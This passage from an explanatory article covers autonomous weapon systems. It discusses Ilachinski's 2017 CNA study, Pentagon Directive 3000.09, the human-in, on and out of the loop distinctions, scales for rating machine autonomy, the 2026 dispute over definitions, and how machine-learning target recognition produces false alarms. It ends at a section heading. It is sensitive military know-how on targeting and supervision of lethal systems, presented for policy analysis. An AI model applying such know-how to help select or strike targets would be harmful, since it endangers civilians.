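# Autonomous weapon systems and the military problems of delegating decisions to AI

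## What autonomous weapons are and what the 2017 study examined

An autonomous weapon system is a weapon that, once activated, can select targets and use force against them without further human intervention. Armed forces have for decades had weapons that fit this description in a limited way, such as guns that shoot down incoming missiles on their own and small aircraft that circle over an area until they detect an enemy radar and then dive into it. The newer development is machine learning, in which engineers train a program on examples instead of writing its rules by hand. Militaries now use it for a growing share of the work of finding, choosing and attacking targets.

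Public argument about these weapons mostly concerns whether they should be legal. A military that has settled that question to its own satisfaction still has practical problems. The weapon may mistake a bus for a missile launcher. Its behaviour may surprise the people who built it. The operator who is supposed to stop it may notice too late, and the tests that cleared it may have missed all of this. The most systematic early study of such problems came from CNA, an American research organisation. Ilachinski (2017), in *AI, Robots, and Swarms*, examined what the Pentagon would have to sort out before it could rely on autonomous weapons. (The Pentagon is the US Department of Defense, which the second Trump administration has rebranded the Department of War.)

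### One engagement, step by step

Suppose an air force wants to destroy an enemy air-defence radar mounted on a truck. American planners divide the job into six steps: find, fix, track, target, engage and assess. The force first finds the radar, for example when a drone's antenna picks up its pulses. It then fixes the radar by identifying it and locating it precisely enough to aim at. Because the truck may drive off, the force tracks it with sensors and keeps updating its position. The decision to attack comes in the target step, when a commander, usually with a staff, checks that the object is what it seems to be and that the rules allow an attack, weighs the harm to anyone nearby, picks a weapon, and orders the strike or calls it off. The force then engages the radar by launching the weapon and guiding it in. Finally, it assesses whether the strike worked. The radar may have gone quiet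 because a missile hit it or because its crew switched it off, and if nobody can tell which, the sequence may have to start again.

A machine can take over part of each of these steps. The Pentagon's current policy, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), known as Directive 3000.09, classes a weapon as semi-autonomous if a person selects the individual target or the specific group of targets. Such a weapon may still acquire, track and identify potential targets, alert an operator to them, rank the ones selected, time the shot and home in at the end. A weapon that selects the targets itself is an autonomous weapon system.

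The classification therefore depends on who selects the target, which in turn depends largely on what counts as a "specific group". A particular formation of enemy tanks is a specific group, so an operator who tells a weapon to attack that formation has selected the target. A model of tank is not a specific group, so an operator who tells the weapon to attack any tank of that model within some area has left the selection to the machine.

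### In, on and out of the loop

Analysts describe the human role in an autonomous weapon system by whether a person is in, on or out of the loop that runs from sensing to action.

A human is in the loop when the weapon engages only what a person has selected. An early case is the German Wren torpedo of the Second World War. A crew chose a ship and fired, and an acoustic seeker then steered the torpedo towards the ship's noise. Ilachinski counts it as effectively the first autonomously guided munition, but people use the word loosely, and in the Pentagon's present terms a homing torpedo would normally be semi-autonomous. Nobody controls the torpedo after launch, and a seeker of that kind steers towards any ship's propeller noise. The Pentagon still allows "fire and forget" munitions into the semi-autonomous class if crews use tactics that make it as likely as possible that the chosen target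 is the only one within the seeker's reach when it switches on. The crew exercises control by choosing where, when and in what direction to fire.

A weapon with a human "on the loop" selects and engages targets by itself while a person watches and can stop it. The usual example is the Phalanx, a radar-guided 20-millimetre gun that warships carry as a last defence against missiles. It handles everything from detection to firing because an incoming missile leaves the crew very little time. According to Ilachinski, at least 30 countries had supervised defensive systems like this in late 2016, and had used them only against objects such as missiles, rockets and aircraft, never against people. He also warns that correcting a malfunction always takes time, since the operator has to notice that something is wrong, understand it, and choose a command that will fix it.

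Humans are out of the loop when no one approves each engagement or can intervene. Israel's Harpy is a loitering munition, something between a drone and a cruise missile. It flies a search pattern over a designated area and, when it detects radar emissions that match its preset criteria, dives into the source. Its operators choose the area and the type of target, but not the specific radar it attacks. In 2017, Ilachinski thought it might be the only fully autonomous weapon in service.

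A few pages earlier, though, Ilachinski lists the same Harpy among the supervised weapons. The slip is easy to make because these labels describe how a force uses a weapon at least as much as the weapon itself. He notes that the categories overlap on purpose, since one system can run in different modes during different phases of a mission. For example, a Phalanx in automatic mode with nobody at the console is, for practical purposes, a weapon with the human out of the loop.

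### Why militaries want autonomy

Speed is the most obvious attraction of autonomy. Missile defence and cyber operations already happen too fast for a person to make a meaningful decision. Autonomy allows longer missions, too. A pilot in a cockpit has a nominal limit of about 12 hours, while an aircraft that flies itself can keep sensors and weapons over a distant area for as long as its fuel lasts. Using autonomous systems also keeps people away from the most dangerous work, such as clearing mined roads or entering contaminated ground.

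The fourth attraction, operation without a data link, mattered most in 2017. A remotely piloted aircraft usually depends on a satellite connection to its pilot, and if the enemy jams that connection, the aircraft can't complete its mission. Water weakens radio signals, so an uncrewed submarine has to plan its path and avoid obstacles by itself even when no enemy is jamming it. The Pentagon had expanded its inventory of uncrewed aircraft from 163 in 2003 to nearly 11,000 in 2013, buying most of the larger ones for Iraq and Afghanistan, where hardly anyone contested the airspace. By the time Ilachinski wrote, American planners had turned to the Asia-Pacific region and to opponents with modern air defences.

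He is more doubtful that autonomy will save money. A Predator drone needs few people to fly it but many more to plan its missions, maintain it and analyse the data it collects, and he thinks autonomy might as easily raise a system's lifetime cost as lower it.

These advantages are hard to reconcile with human supervision. Autonomy is most useful where events move too fast for a person or where no signal gets through, and a supervisor can do least in those same situations. Nobody can call back a weapon while it is operating through jamming, for example. The Pentagon tries to deal with this by setting limits in advance. Its 2023 directive requires a weapon to complete its engagements within a time and an area that match the commander's intent, and otherwise to break off or request further instructions. Without a link, the weapon can only break off, and it can do so only if it can detect that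 it has exceeded its limits.

### Two meanings of autonomy

Ilachinski's definition of "autonomous" is more demanding than the Pentagon's. In his terms, an automated system carries out scripted responses to well-defined tasks, typically in an unchanging environment. An autonomous system can "independently compose and select among alternative courses of action" to reach a goal. It draws on some understanding of the world, itself and its situation, and it has to cope with circumstances that nobody programmed or anticipated. The Pentagon defines autonomy functionally, by who selects the target, regardless of how sophisticated the machine is.

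The two definitions classify the same weapons differently. The Harpy is autonomous by the Pentagon's definition, but by Ilachinski's it seems merely automated, because it compares signals with a preset list and flies into the source of any match. An aircraft that plots its own route, evades defences nobody had mapped and changes its plan partway through would be autonomous by Ilachinski's definition, but the Pentagon would call it semi-autonomous if a person had picked the target.

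He mixes the two. He lists the Pentagon's three classes directly below his own definition, as if they were subdivisions of it, and he sometimes treats autonomous systems as having existed since the 1940s and sometimes as not existing yet. This matters because his warnings about unpredictability apply fully to machines that compose their own plans, but much less to a Harpy, whose targeting criteria an engineer can look up.

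The Pentagon's definition has changed little since the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2012), which Ilachinski worked from and misread as a ban on lethal fully autonomous weapons. According to *Exploring the 2023 US Directive on Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, the 2012 definition became widely used in the international debate, which had no agreed definition of its own. In *DoD Autonomous Weapons Policy*, Scharre (2023), who led the drafting group for the original directive, calls the January 2023 reissue its first major update. Human Rights Watch (2023) points out that the reissue dropped the word "human" before "operator" but defined an operator as a person, so the definition still refers to a human operator.

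### Why nobody can read a neural network's rules

Even a weapon that does not make its own plans may be hard to predict if it recognises targets with a neural network, the kind of program behind most recent progress in AI. Ilachinski (2017) uses two game-playing programs to explain why in *Artificial Intelligence & Autonomy*, a shorter companion to the January report.

The older one is Deep Blue, the IBM program that beat the chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997. Its designers wrote by hand the function that scored each position, and grandmasters helped refine it. The machine applied this function to about 200 million positions a second. This method fails for the board game Go. A typical turn offers roughly 35 legal moves in chess and roughly 250 in Go. Looking six turns ahead, three for each side, therefore means scoring about $35^6$, or two billion, positions in chess and about $250^6$,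 or 250 trillion, in Go. At Deep Blue's speed, the chess calculation takes about ten seconds and the Go calculation about two weeks.

AlphaGo, which Google's DeepMind built, used neural networks to avoid most of that search. One network picked out promising moves and another judged how good a position was. A neural network consists of layers of simple units called nodes. Each node multiplies the numbers that reach it by adjustable "weights", adds up the results and passes the total through a fixed function:

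$$y = f(w_1x_1 + w_2x_2 + \dots + w_nx_n + b)$$

Here the $x$'s are the inputs, the $w$'s are the weights, $b$ is another adjustable number, and $y$ is the output, which goes to the next layer. The first layer of the move-picking network receives the board position, and the last layer produces a probability for each possible move.

At the start the weights are more or less random and so are the suggested moves. The engineers then show the network a position from a real game together with the move that a strong player made. Suppose the network had given that move a probability of 2%. The engineers have a formula for the size of this error, $L$, and a procedure called backpropagation works out, for each weight, whether raising or lowering it slightly would make the error smaller. Every weight then shifts a little in the helpful direction:

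$$w \leftarrow w - \eta\,\frac{\partial L}{\partial w}$$

The fraction is the slope of the error with respect to that weight, and $\eta$ is a small number that sets the step size. DeepMind did this with about 30 million moves from human games. AlphaGo then played several million games against itself and learned from the results.

Nobody wrote down rules of good play for AlphaGo during this process, which produced a huge table of numbers, called weights. The engineers can print every weight and repeat any calculation exactly, but no single weight means anything on its own. Each one helps determine how AlphaGo judges a great many positions, and what AlphaGo has learned about Go is spread across all of them. Ilachinski calls this unknowability irreducible, which may be too strong, because researchers have since learned to identify what some parts of some networks respond to. That work is still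 far from giving a weapons tester a list of rules to check.

Ilachinski illustrates the consequences with the March 2016 match between AlphaGo and Lee Sedol, who had won 18 world titles. On move 37 of the second game, AlphaGo placed a stone where experts thought no human player would have put it. Ilachinski writes that Lee was so stunned that he left the room for 15 minutes to recover. The program's builders had trained it to win, but they could not have derived that move from anything they had written.

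The Go move that astonished Lee is a good illustration but rather thin evidence. Go has fixed rules, both players see the whole board, and the final score shows who was right, so a surprising move can at worst lose a game. Programs that aren't neural networks can also surprise people. Deep Blue stunned Kasparov with a move that one of its designers later suggested was caused by a programming bug. Deep Blue's designers could search its code for the bug afterwards, but a network that has learned to mistake a bus for a launcher has no faulty line of code to find. For Ilachinski, the Pentagon's entry into what he calls the Robotic Age will be marked by a weapon astonishing its operator as much as that move astonished Lee.

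### The 2017 study

CNA, originally short for Center for Naval Analyses, is a not-for-profit research organisation in Arlington, Virginia, and the Navy is still its natural client. Ilachinski does not name his study's sponsor, but the contract number at the front begins with N00014, the code of the Office of Naval Research, and he addresses his advice to the Navy and the Pentagon.

The January 2017 report has more than 250 pages and over 725 footnotes. The October paper is an expanded version of its executive summary, at fewer than 30 pages. Below, "the 2017 study" refers to both documents. The study is both a survey and an argument. Ilachinski drew on published research and official reports, so it is better at showing that a problem exists in principle than at showing how often it causes trouble in practice. His background probably shaped the study too. He had spent years simulating combat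 as a crowd of simple agents following local rules, and had published a book on the subject in 2004, which may explain why so much of the report is about unpredictability.

He found four gaps in the Pentagon's readiness:

1. Commercial and academic AI develops much faster than the Pentagon's procurement process can buy it.
2. The Pentagon underrates how unpredictable autonomous systems are, and its testing practices take no account of it.
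3. Nobody has an agreed framework for describing autonomy, or for the trust that operators place in it.
4. The people who design autonomous systems work apart from those who plan how to use them, and the plans usually assume the limits of a human crew.

The January report ends with ten studies that Ilachinski wanted someone to carry out:

- Set up a dialogue between commercial developers and the Pentagon.
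- Develop a framework for autonomy that makes sense in military operations.
- Devise measures of how well autonomous systems perform.
- Use new kinds of simulation, such as multi-agent models, to explore uncertain behaviour.
- Use wargames to work out new concepts of operation.
- Write new testing standards.
- Investigate how humans and machines work together, including how much an operator can handle.
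- Work out how autonomous systems would fit into existing forces.
- Examine their exposure to cyber attack.
- Examine how ethical objections, or an international ban, would affect operations.

Much of this is the kind of work CNA does, and Ilachinski openly presents the whole subject as an opportunity for military operations research. In October he proposed two more studies. One would look at military uses of AI beyond autonomous weapons. The other would examine how much data, and what kind, the Pentagon would need to train its own systems, which he thought official reports had barely addressed. AlphaGo learned from millions of games, and no armed force has records of that many battles.

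## How autonomy is classified and measured

Researchers have tried to measure or classify machine autonomy since the 1970s. The lack of a universally accepted scheme is the third of four gaps that the 2017 study identifies. Ilachinski gives definitions from 14 sources, including a dictionary, AI textbooks and the Pentagon's directive. He also lists 19 kinds of autonomy from the research literature, such as "belief autonomy" and "energy autonomy". As late as November 2016, the Pentagon's dictionary of military terms had no entry for "autonomy".

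The disagreement matters because people with different jobs have to use the word with each other. The programme manager who orders an autonomous vehicle, the engineer who builds it and the officer who uses it in war may each have a different machine in mind.

### Ten levels for sharing a decision

The oldest scale still in wide use comes from research at MIT on remotely operated undersea vehicles. Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank published it in 1978. It ranks the ways in which a person and a computer can share a decision. For an officer who has to choose which enemy radar to attack, the levels would look like this:

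1. The computer offers no help, and the officer finds and picks the target herself.
2. The computer lists all the possible targets.
3. The computer narrows the list to a few.
4. The computer suggests one target.
5. The computer suggests one target and attacks it if the officer approves.
6. The computer suggests one target and attacks it after a set time unless the officer vetoes the attack.
7. The computer attacks and then always informs the officer.
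8. The computer attacks and informs the officer only if she asks.
9. The computer attacks and itself determines whether to inform her.
10. The computer decides everything, acts, and ignores the officer.

(Ilachinski's report has the same text for levels 6 and 7, apparently by mistake. Level 7 here follows the version that researchers usually reproduce.)

For weapons, the most important step is from level 5 to level 6, because a weapon at level 6 will fire even if the officer is distracted, while one at level 5 will not. The scale does not measure how long she has to object, so a system that gives her an hour and one that gives her two seconds are both at level 6.

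The numbers also only rank the levels, so level 8 isn't twice as autonomous as level 4. The criterion changes along the scale too. Levels 2 to 4 differ in how many options the computer shows, while levels 7 to 9 differ in what it reports afterwards.

### Separate ratings for separate functions

A single number is a poor measure of autonomy for a machine that does some parts of a job alone and leaves others to a person. Transformer's *What you need to know about autonomous weapons* describes the Bumblebee, an AI-powered drone used in Ukraine. After a person selects the target, the drone can complete the attack by itself, including the final strike. It would be near the bottom of the ten-level scale for choosing a target and near the top for hitting it.

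Later researchers dealt with this by dividing the job up. In 1999 Mica Endsley and David Kaber kept ten levels but organised them around four functions: monitoring the situation, generating options, selecting one and carrying it out. A year later, Raja Parasuraman, Sheridan and Christopher Wickens objected that the existing scales concentrated on deciding and acting, and neglected how a system gathers and interprets information. They gave each of four stages its own rating from low to high:

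- acquiring information
- analysing it
- choosing an action
- carrying the action out

The result is a profile of ratings across the stages. A program that searches satellite images and proposes targets to a staff officer would rate high on the first two stages and low on the last two, a very different profile from the Bumblebee's.

Parasuraman and his co-authors also meant the ratings to guide design. A designer picks a provisional level for each stage and considers how it would affect the operator, whose workload might fall but who might also lose track of the situation or become complacent. The designer adjusts the level, then checks reliability and cost and adjusts it again.

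Ilachinski describes several other schemes that divide up the work differently. Jenay Beer and colleagues published a ten-level scale in 2014 that assigns sensing, planning and acting to the human or the robot at each level. Roboticists organised their machines around those three functions from the 1960s to the 1980s, before many turned to robots that link sensors to actions without a planning step. A research consortium under the Army Research Laboratory preferred five abilities: think, look, talk, move and work. "Talk" is a useful addition because the other scales mostly leave out the problem of a robot that can't explain itself to its operator.

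The version most familiar to military readers uses the observe-orient-decide-act (OODA) loop of the US Air Force colonel John Boyd. Boyd wanted to explain why American pilots in the Korean War beat opponents whose MiG-15s were technically superior. He concluded that the American F-86 had a better view from the cockpit, so its pilots could decide and act sooner. The Air Force Research Laboratory built an 11-level scale around the loop, and NASA used a related eight-level scale to help decide how much autonomy to design into a crewed spacecraft.

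Most of the AI in an autonomous system is used in the "orient" and "decide" steps, while observing requires sensors and acting requires motors or weapons. To orient, the system combines data from several sensors, forms hypotheses about what is out there and compares them with past experience. If a weapon mistakes a bus for a missile launcher at this step, it may then carry out the "decide" and "act" steps correctly, but based on that mistake. An overall autonomy level would not show that the system is weak at orienting.

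Ilachinski's main criticisms of these scales are that the middle levels are vague, that assigning a level takes a lot of subjective judgement, and that none of them takes account of the mission.

### The Pentagon's classes

US Department of Defense Directive 3000.09 classifies weapons only by whether a human or the weapon selects the target. Ilachinski counts human-supervised weapons as a third class, alongside semi-autonomous and autonomous ones, but under the directive they are a kind of autonomous weapon system. On Sheridan and Verplank's scale, the boundary between semi-autonomous and autonomous weapons falls roughly between levels 5 and 6, if the levels describe only the choice of target.

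Ilachinski also describes semi-autonomous systems too strictly. In his description, the machine stops after each task and waits for approval, but the fire-and-forget missiles in that class never do. Michael Horowitz, who oversaw the Pentagon office that rewrote the directive, gave Schneider an example in *Autonomous Weapons 101 + Dario v Hegseth*. A pilot who believes there is an enemy radar ahead fires a missile at it. After flying a certain distance, the missile switches on its seeker, detects a radar and destroys it. Nobody supervises the missile after launch, even though the radar might be on the roof of a school.

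A Harpy would attack that radar with just as little checking, but it counts as autonomous because its crew launches it without a particular radar in mind. The directive therefore classifies weapons by what people knew and chose before launch, and hardly at all by how carefully a person or machine checks the target afterwards.

Ilachinski borrows Scharre's distinction between three roles a human operator can have: being essential to making the weapon work, judging whether the attack is right, and acting as a fail-safe who stops the weapon when something goes wrong. An operator who has to press a button before every shot, but has no time to look at the target, fills the first role without really filling the second, yet the weapon is still classified as semi-autonomous.

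The 2012 edition of the directive also excluded cyber weapons, unarmed vehicles and mines, among others. Excluding mines was a policy choice and doesn't follow from the idea of autonomy, since a mine goes off without anyone choosing its victim. Ilachinski relays a similar worry about unarmed vehicles, that a malfunctioning driverless convoy truck can kill a bystander just as a stray weapon can.

### Scoring the mission, the surroundings and the machine

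The most ambitious attempt to bring in context came from the National Institute of Standards and Technology, the US government's standards body. Its framework, Autonomy Levels for Unmanned Systems or ALFUS, dates from 2004. It covers any uncrewed system, whether for war, rescue, factories or medicine, and scores it on three axes:

- Mission complexity rises with such things as the length of the mission, the amount of coordination it takes and the rules of engagement.
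- Environmental complexity rises with difficult terrain, bad weather, poor light and radio interference.
- Human independence rises as the system senses, plans and communicates more without a person.

Each axis summarises more detailed measurements. One measurement for independence, for example, is the percentage of a mission that the system plans and carries out with its own processors. An overall autonomy level then comes from what is in effect a weighted average:

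$$A = w_M M + w_E E + w_H H, \qquad w_M + w_E + w_H = 1$$

Here $M$, $E$ and $H$ are the scores for mission, environment and human independence, and each $w$ is the weight an assessor gives to the corresponding score.

Consider two invented robots, each scored from 1 to 10 on every axis. One patrols the inside of a fenced depot. Its job is simple and its surroundings hardly change, but it runs for days without help, so it scores 2, 2 and 8. The other disposes of bombs in a damaged street. The job and the surroundings are much harder, but a soldier steers every movement by remote control, so it scores 6, 5 and 1. With equal weights, both have an autonomy level of 4:

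$$\frac{2+2+8}{3} = \frac{6+5+1}{3} = 4$$

The two robots share almost nothing except that average. In fact, 55 of the 1,000 possible sets of scores average exactly 4. Changing the weights separates the robots, but which one comes out ahead depends on the weights:

| Weighting | Patrol robot (2, 2, 8) | Bomb-disposal robot (6, 5, 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Equal weights | 4 | 4 |
| Independence counts double | 5 | 3.25 |
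| Mission counts double | 3.5 | 4.5 |

ALFUS has no objective way to choose the weights and no standard way to break a mission into tasks. Ilachinski thinks these are two of its central weaknesses. He adds that ALFUS treats more autonomy as better by default, even though a remotely controlled robot may be the better tool for disarming a bomb. He also cites a 2014 report by two Army engineers, Phillip Durst and Wendell Gray, who found ALFUS "too vague and too complex" for testing. It had no test procedures, and it was hard to apply widely because it required measuring the environment as well as the machine.

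Its designers meant the autonomy level to refer mainly to human independence, with the mission and the environment as context. Reporting all three scores loses much less information than reporting a single level. A buyer can tell roughly what two robots can do if one is scored "2, 2, 8" and the other "6, 5, 1", but not if both are described only as "level 4".

### Why the Defense Science Board wanted to abandon levels

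In 2012 the Defense Science Board, a panel of outside experts that advises the Pentagon, recommended that the department stop debating levels of autonomy. According to Ilachinski, the Board accepted that levels may capture part of what makes a system autonomous, but objected that they don't show how to build such a system because they don't identify the steps involved.

If a programme office orders "a level 4 ground robot", for example, a contractor could deliver either of the two robots. If the office then asks for level 5, the contractor could raise the bomb-disposal robot's independence score from 1 to 4, which brings the average to 5, without making it any better at disposing of bombs. The robot might even do the job worse if the soldier now has less control over the most delicate steps.

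The Board also objected that levels treat autonomy as a property of the vehicle, when every autonomous system is a "joint human-machine cognitive system". The patrol robot needs a guard who will answer its alarms, and the bomb-disposal robot needs a trained driver, a good camera view and a reliable radio link. Developers who concentrate on the vehicle's level may neglect these needs and produce what the Board called brittle designs, which work in the expected conditions but fail badly outside them.

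Researchers disagreed about how autonomy relates to human involvement. Some assumed that a more autonomous robot needs less contact with people, while others assumed it needs more contact, or more sophisticated contact. Both can be true, since a robot that needs no steering may still have to discuss a change of plan.

### The framework the Board proposed instead

The Board's replacement, the Autonomous System Reference Framework, has three views of a system and no overall score.

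The first concerns who in the chain of command makes which decisions. In a strike by several drones, a mission commander allocates the drones to targets, a section leader coordinates a group of them, and a pilot or sensor operator manages an individual vehicle. Each could delegate different tasks to a machine. The Board thought that some existing technology was going unused, such as scenario-planning software for mission commanders and software that monitors a vehicle's health for pilots and sensor operators.

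In the second view, autonomy varies over the course of a mission. A drone may be able to land itself but still need a person for targeting, so assigning a single level to the whole flight makes little sense. People and machines may also swap roles partway through, for example when an unexpected air-defence battery makes the original route unusable.

The third view is about what designers give up in return for more autonomy. The Board compared a system to a balloon. Autonomy can expand what the system does, but if the designers push too far in one direction, the balloon pops. It named five trade-offs:

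| Trade-off | What designers have to balance | What may go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Fitness | Top performance on expected missions against the ability to cope with new ones | The system becomes brittle |
| Plans | Following a plan efficiently against noticing that it no longer fits | The system sticks to the wrong plan |
| Impact | Using information to reach the goal against letting in harmful information | Coordination becomes costly |
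| Perspectives | Attention to one vehicle against coordination of many | People get too much data and decide more slowly |
| Responsibility | Short-term goals against long-term ones | Collaboration breaks down |

These questions distinguish the two robots much better than an average does. A designer of the patrol robot would worry about plans, such as what it does when somebody parks a truck across its usual route. Perspectives matter more for the bomb-disposal robot, since a soldier who watches its camera closely may not notice what happens elsewhere in the street.

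The framework doesn't measure anything, however. A designer can use it as a reminder that a robot may stick to a bad plan, but it has no test for how likely that is and no rule for how much efficiency to give up to prevent it. The Board offered it as a starting point, and Ilachinski judged it even less specific than ALFUS.

In 2017, the Pentagon therefore had no framework that combined sensible questions with a sound scoring method. ALFUS had no sound way to combine its scores, and the Board's outline contained useful questions without any scores. Ilachinski's third gap is the lack of a framework that provides both and connects theory, design, testing and operations. He suggested building on ALFUS and the Board's outline, although work on ALFUS had largely stalled.

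The framework he asked for would be hard to build because it would have to be objective, fit existing systems and anticipate future ones. He says that as machines approach full autonomy, describing their behaviour becomes more like describing human behaviour, for which nobody has a satisfactory scale either. He cites a survey of research on human-robot teamwork that found 42 different metrics in 29 papers, most of which failed to capture what the person and the robot could do together.

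Ilachinski calls the lack of a common language a major impediment to developing autonomous weapons. His evidence is mostly that people disagree about terms. It would be stronger if he had traced the failure of particular weapons programmes to their vocabulary.

The Air Force made another attempt soon afterwards. *Autonomous Horizons* (Zacharias, Rogers and colleagues, 2019) organised the subject around a system's proficiency, its flexibility and the trust that people can place in it. Proficiency covers how a system responds to its situation, adapts its reasoning, works with other machines and learns from experience. The book also proposed a common framework of component functions for developers to build with. This approach is closer to what the Defense Science Board had asked for than another scale of levels would have been. The book carries a disclaimer that its views aren't necessarily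 those of the Air Force or the Pentagon.

### What simple levels are good for

The Board's criticism is convincing as advice to designers but less so as a reason to drop levels altogether, since most people who need to know about a weapon's autonomy aren't designing it.

A level such as "it fires unless you stop it" is very useful to an operator who takes over a console in the middle of an attack, because she has to know at once whether the weapon will fire without her approval. Similarly, carmakers use a scale from 0 to 5 for driving automation partly because a driver has to know whether she must watch the road.

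Levels also help buyers, as long as they describe a specific function. A contract can state that a weapon must not fire until a person approves the target, which is level 5 on the old scale, and a tester can check whether it ever fires without approval. A requirement such as "The system shall balance short-term and long-term goals" is much harder to enforce. NASA's use of a scale for its spacecraft suggests that levels can also help with design when engineers apply them to each function separately.

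Law and policy need categories so that people can decide whether a rule applies. Under Directive 3000.09, for example, a weapon's class helps determine whether it needs approval from senior officials. A profile with dozens of scores would describe the weapon better, but an official would still have to set a cutoff for approval.

A simple scale can also take account of the surroundings if a commander can change the setting. *How the United States can take the lead in autonomous warfare*, a 2026 opinion column in The Blaze, proposes using the three commands that already govern when American air-defence crews may fire. "Weapons hold" allows them to fire only in self-defence or on a specific order. "Weapons tight" allows attacks on targets positively identified as hostile, and "weapons free" allows attacks on anything not positively identified as friendly. For autonomous weapons, the column suggests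 "hold" in a crowded city such as Tehran and a looser setting for warships in the Taiwan Strait.

The idea is attractive because officers already understand the commands, but the commands grant permission and don't measure ability. The safety of "weapons tight" depends on how reliably the machine identifies targets, which a commander would need to know before giving the order. The column also assumes there would be little civilian shipping in the strait during a war.

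### The dispute over terms in 2026

In February 2026, the old argument about definitions became a commercial and political dispute. According to Human Rights Watch's *US Military’s Dangerous Slide Toward Fully Autonomous Killing* (2026), the AI company Anthropic refused to let the Pentagon use its products for fully autonomous weapons or for mass surveillance of US citizens. On 27 February, the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, ordered officials to designate the company a "supply chain risk".

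Anthropic used "fully autonomous" to mean weapons that select and engage targets with no human involvement. The Pentagon's term, "autonomous weapon system", is broader. It includes a Phalanx gun in automatic mode even if a sailor is watching and can switch it off, but the sailor's involvement means the gun isn't fully autonomous in Anthropic's sense. Negotiators using these similar terms could therefore disagree about whether the Navy had been operating such weapons for decades.

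OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon within hours. According to Transformer, the agreement included a promise that nobody would use OpenAI's technology "to direct autonomous weapons systems", and it referred to Directive 3000.09. If the directive's definitions apply, the promise doesn't cover semi-autonomous weapons such as the Bumblebee, whose targets a person selects. OpenAI also said that its models would run only in the cloud and not on the weapons, a separate and perhaps more practical limit.

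The same confusion arises over whether autonomous weapons already exist. Transformer reported in March that no weapon in use was fully autonomous, since people were still involved somewhere between finding a target and hitting it. Horowitz told Schneider that about 40 militaries had deployed autonomous weapon systems since the early 1980s. These statements are compatible, because Horowitz was counting weapons like the Phalanx. He thinks the existing weapons make it harder to ban new ones, since a carelessly worded ban could include missile defences that hardly anyone wants to give up.

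Horowitz and Lauren Kahn, another former Pentagon adviser, took this further in October in *The Autonomous Weapons Debate (Still) Has a Definition Problem*, published by the Council on Foreign Relations. They argue that people should ask how autonomous a weapon is, meaning how much discretion it has in selecting and engaging targets, rather than whether it is autonomous. This depends on both the technology and how people choose to use it. At the time, negotiators in Geneva had only recently agreed on a way to characterise lethal autonomous weapons and still had no definition, although defining them has been part of their task for the past decade.

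Treating autonomy as a matter of degree fits the technology better than a yes-or-no test. But it has the same problem as levels of autonomy, because someone still has to decide how to measure discretion, and a law that limits discretion needs a threshold. Horowitz also has a stake in the argument because he oversaw the revision of the directive whose terms are now in dispute.

Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, argues that the Pentagon's existing definitions should be updated rather than replaced. The meaning of a "specific group" of targets is one obvious candidate for clarification. Warner and Romansky (2026), in *The lack of a shared lexicon is undermining responsible AI-military integration*, want a common vocabulary for military AI across the armed services, government agencies and other countries. Ilachinski asked for much the same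 thing nearly ten years earlier.

Better definitions of autonomous weapons would still leave out some of the most important military AI. Horowitz and Kahn separate the use of a weapon from the earlier stage, when staff work out what to attack. Some militaries now use AI decision-support systems at that earlier stage to identify and recommend targets. These systems aren't weapons, and a person decides whether to pass a recommended target on. Even if software found a target, identified it and ranked it first, the missile that hits it may have very little autonomy.

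## Recognising targets with machine learning

Software that recommends targets has to recognise them first, and so does a weapon that selects its own. Both usually use neural networks trained on labelled images. According to Opinio Juris' *Testing the Limits* (2026), the Pentagon has used machine vision in targeting since 2021, including to identify targets in Iraq, Syria and Yemen.

### From an image to an alert

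Suppose a drone films farmland where a truck-mounted missile launcher stands at the edge of a wood and a bus drives along a road.

The camera first has to collect enough detail. If each pixel covers 25 centimetres of ground, a truck 8 metres long is only 32 pixels long, and the features that distinguish a launcher from a truck carrying pipes may take up three or four pixels. Dust, rain, branches or a bad angle can hide those features, and later processing cannot recover them.

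A detector then draws a box around anything that might matter. It may miss a launcher under trees, draw a box around a shadow, or count one truck several times as the truck moves through the video. *Self-Supervised Real-Time Tracking of Military Vehicles in Low-FPS UAV Footage* (2025) points out that detection on single frames often gives an intelligence officer nothing to act on, so the software also has to track each object from frame to frame.

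Next, a classifier gives each box a raw score for every label it has learned, such as launcher, truck and bus. A common formula turns the raw scores, $z$, into confidence scores, $p$, that add up to 1:

$$p_k = \frac{e^{z_k}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

If the raw scores are 4 for launcher, 2 for truck and 1 for bus, the confidence scores are about 0.84, 0.11 and 0.04. The formula only compares the scores of the labels on the list. A combine harvester, which has no label on the list, could also get 0.84 for launcher if its raw scores for truck and bus are far enough below its raw score for launcher.

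Finally, the software compares the score with a threshold that a person has set. If the score is higher, the software alerts an operator or, in an autonomous weapon, lets the attack go ahead. Raising the threshold means the software mistakes fewer buses for launchers but misses more real launchers.

### Why a good classifier can raise mostly false alarms

Suppose a classifier flags 95% of targets and wrongly flags 2% of other objects. If 100 of 10,000 objects are targets, it flags 95 targets and 198 other objects, so only about 32% of its alarms are correct. If 1,000 of the 10,000 are targets, it flags 950 targets and 180 other objects, and about 84% of its alarms are correct.

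More generally, let $b$ be the base rate, meaning the share of objects that are targets. If the classifier catches a share $s$ of the targets and wrongly flags a share $f$ of everything else, then

$$\text{share of alarms that are right} = \frac{s\,b}{s\,b + f\,(1-b)}$$

| Targets among 10,000 objects | True alarms | False alarms | Share of alarms that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | about 10 | about 200 | 5% |
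| 100 | 95 | 198 | 32% |
| 1,000 | 950 | 180 | 84% |
| 5,000 | 4,750 | 100 | 98% |

Every row of the table describes the same classifier. A manufacturer that tests it on a range where half the vehicles are targets can truthfully report that 98% of its alarms are right, but about 95% will be wrong when an army uses it to look for ten launchers in a populated region. The share of correct alarms can also fall during a war without any change to the software, because each successful strike leaves fewer targets among the same number of other objects.

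Overall accuracy, the share of all objects that a classifier labels correctly, hides this problem. With 100 targets, the classifier is about 98% accurate, while a program that never raised an alarm would be 99% accurate.

A commander can get rid of many false alarms by raising the threshold. Suppose a stricter setting catches 80% of targets and flags 0.2% of other objects. With 100 targets, it gives 80 true alarms and about 20 false ones, so about 80% of alarms are correct instead of 32%, but it misses 20 targets instead of 5. The crew of a warship might accept many false alarms to avoid missing one missile. In a city, a single false alarm might be a bus full of people. Reducing both kinds of error at once takes a better classifier or better images.

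### When the battlefield differs from the training data

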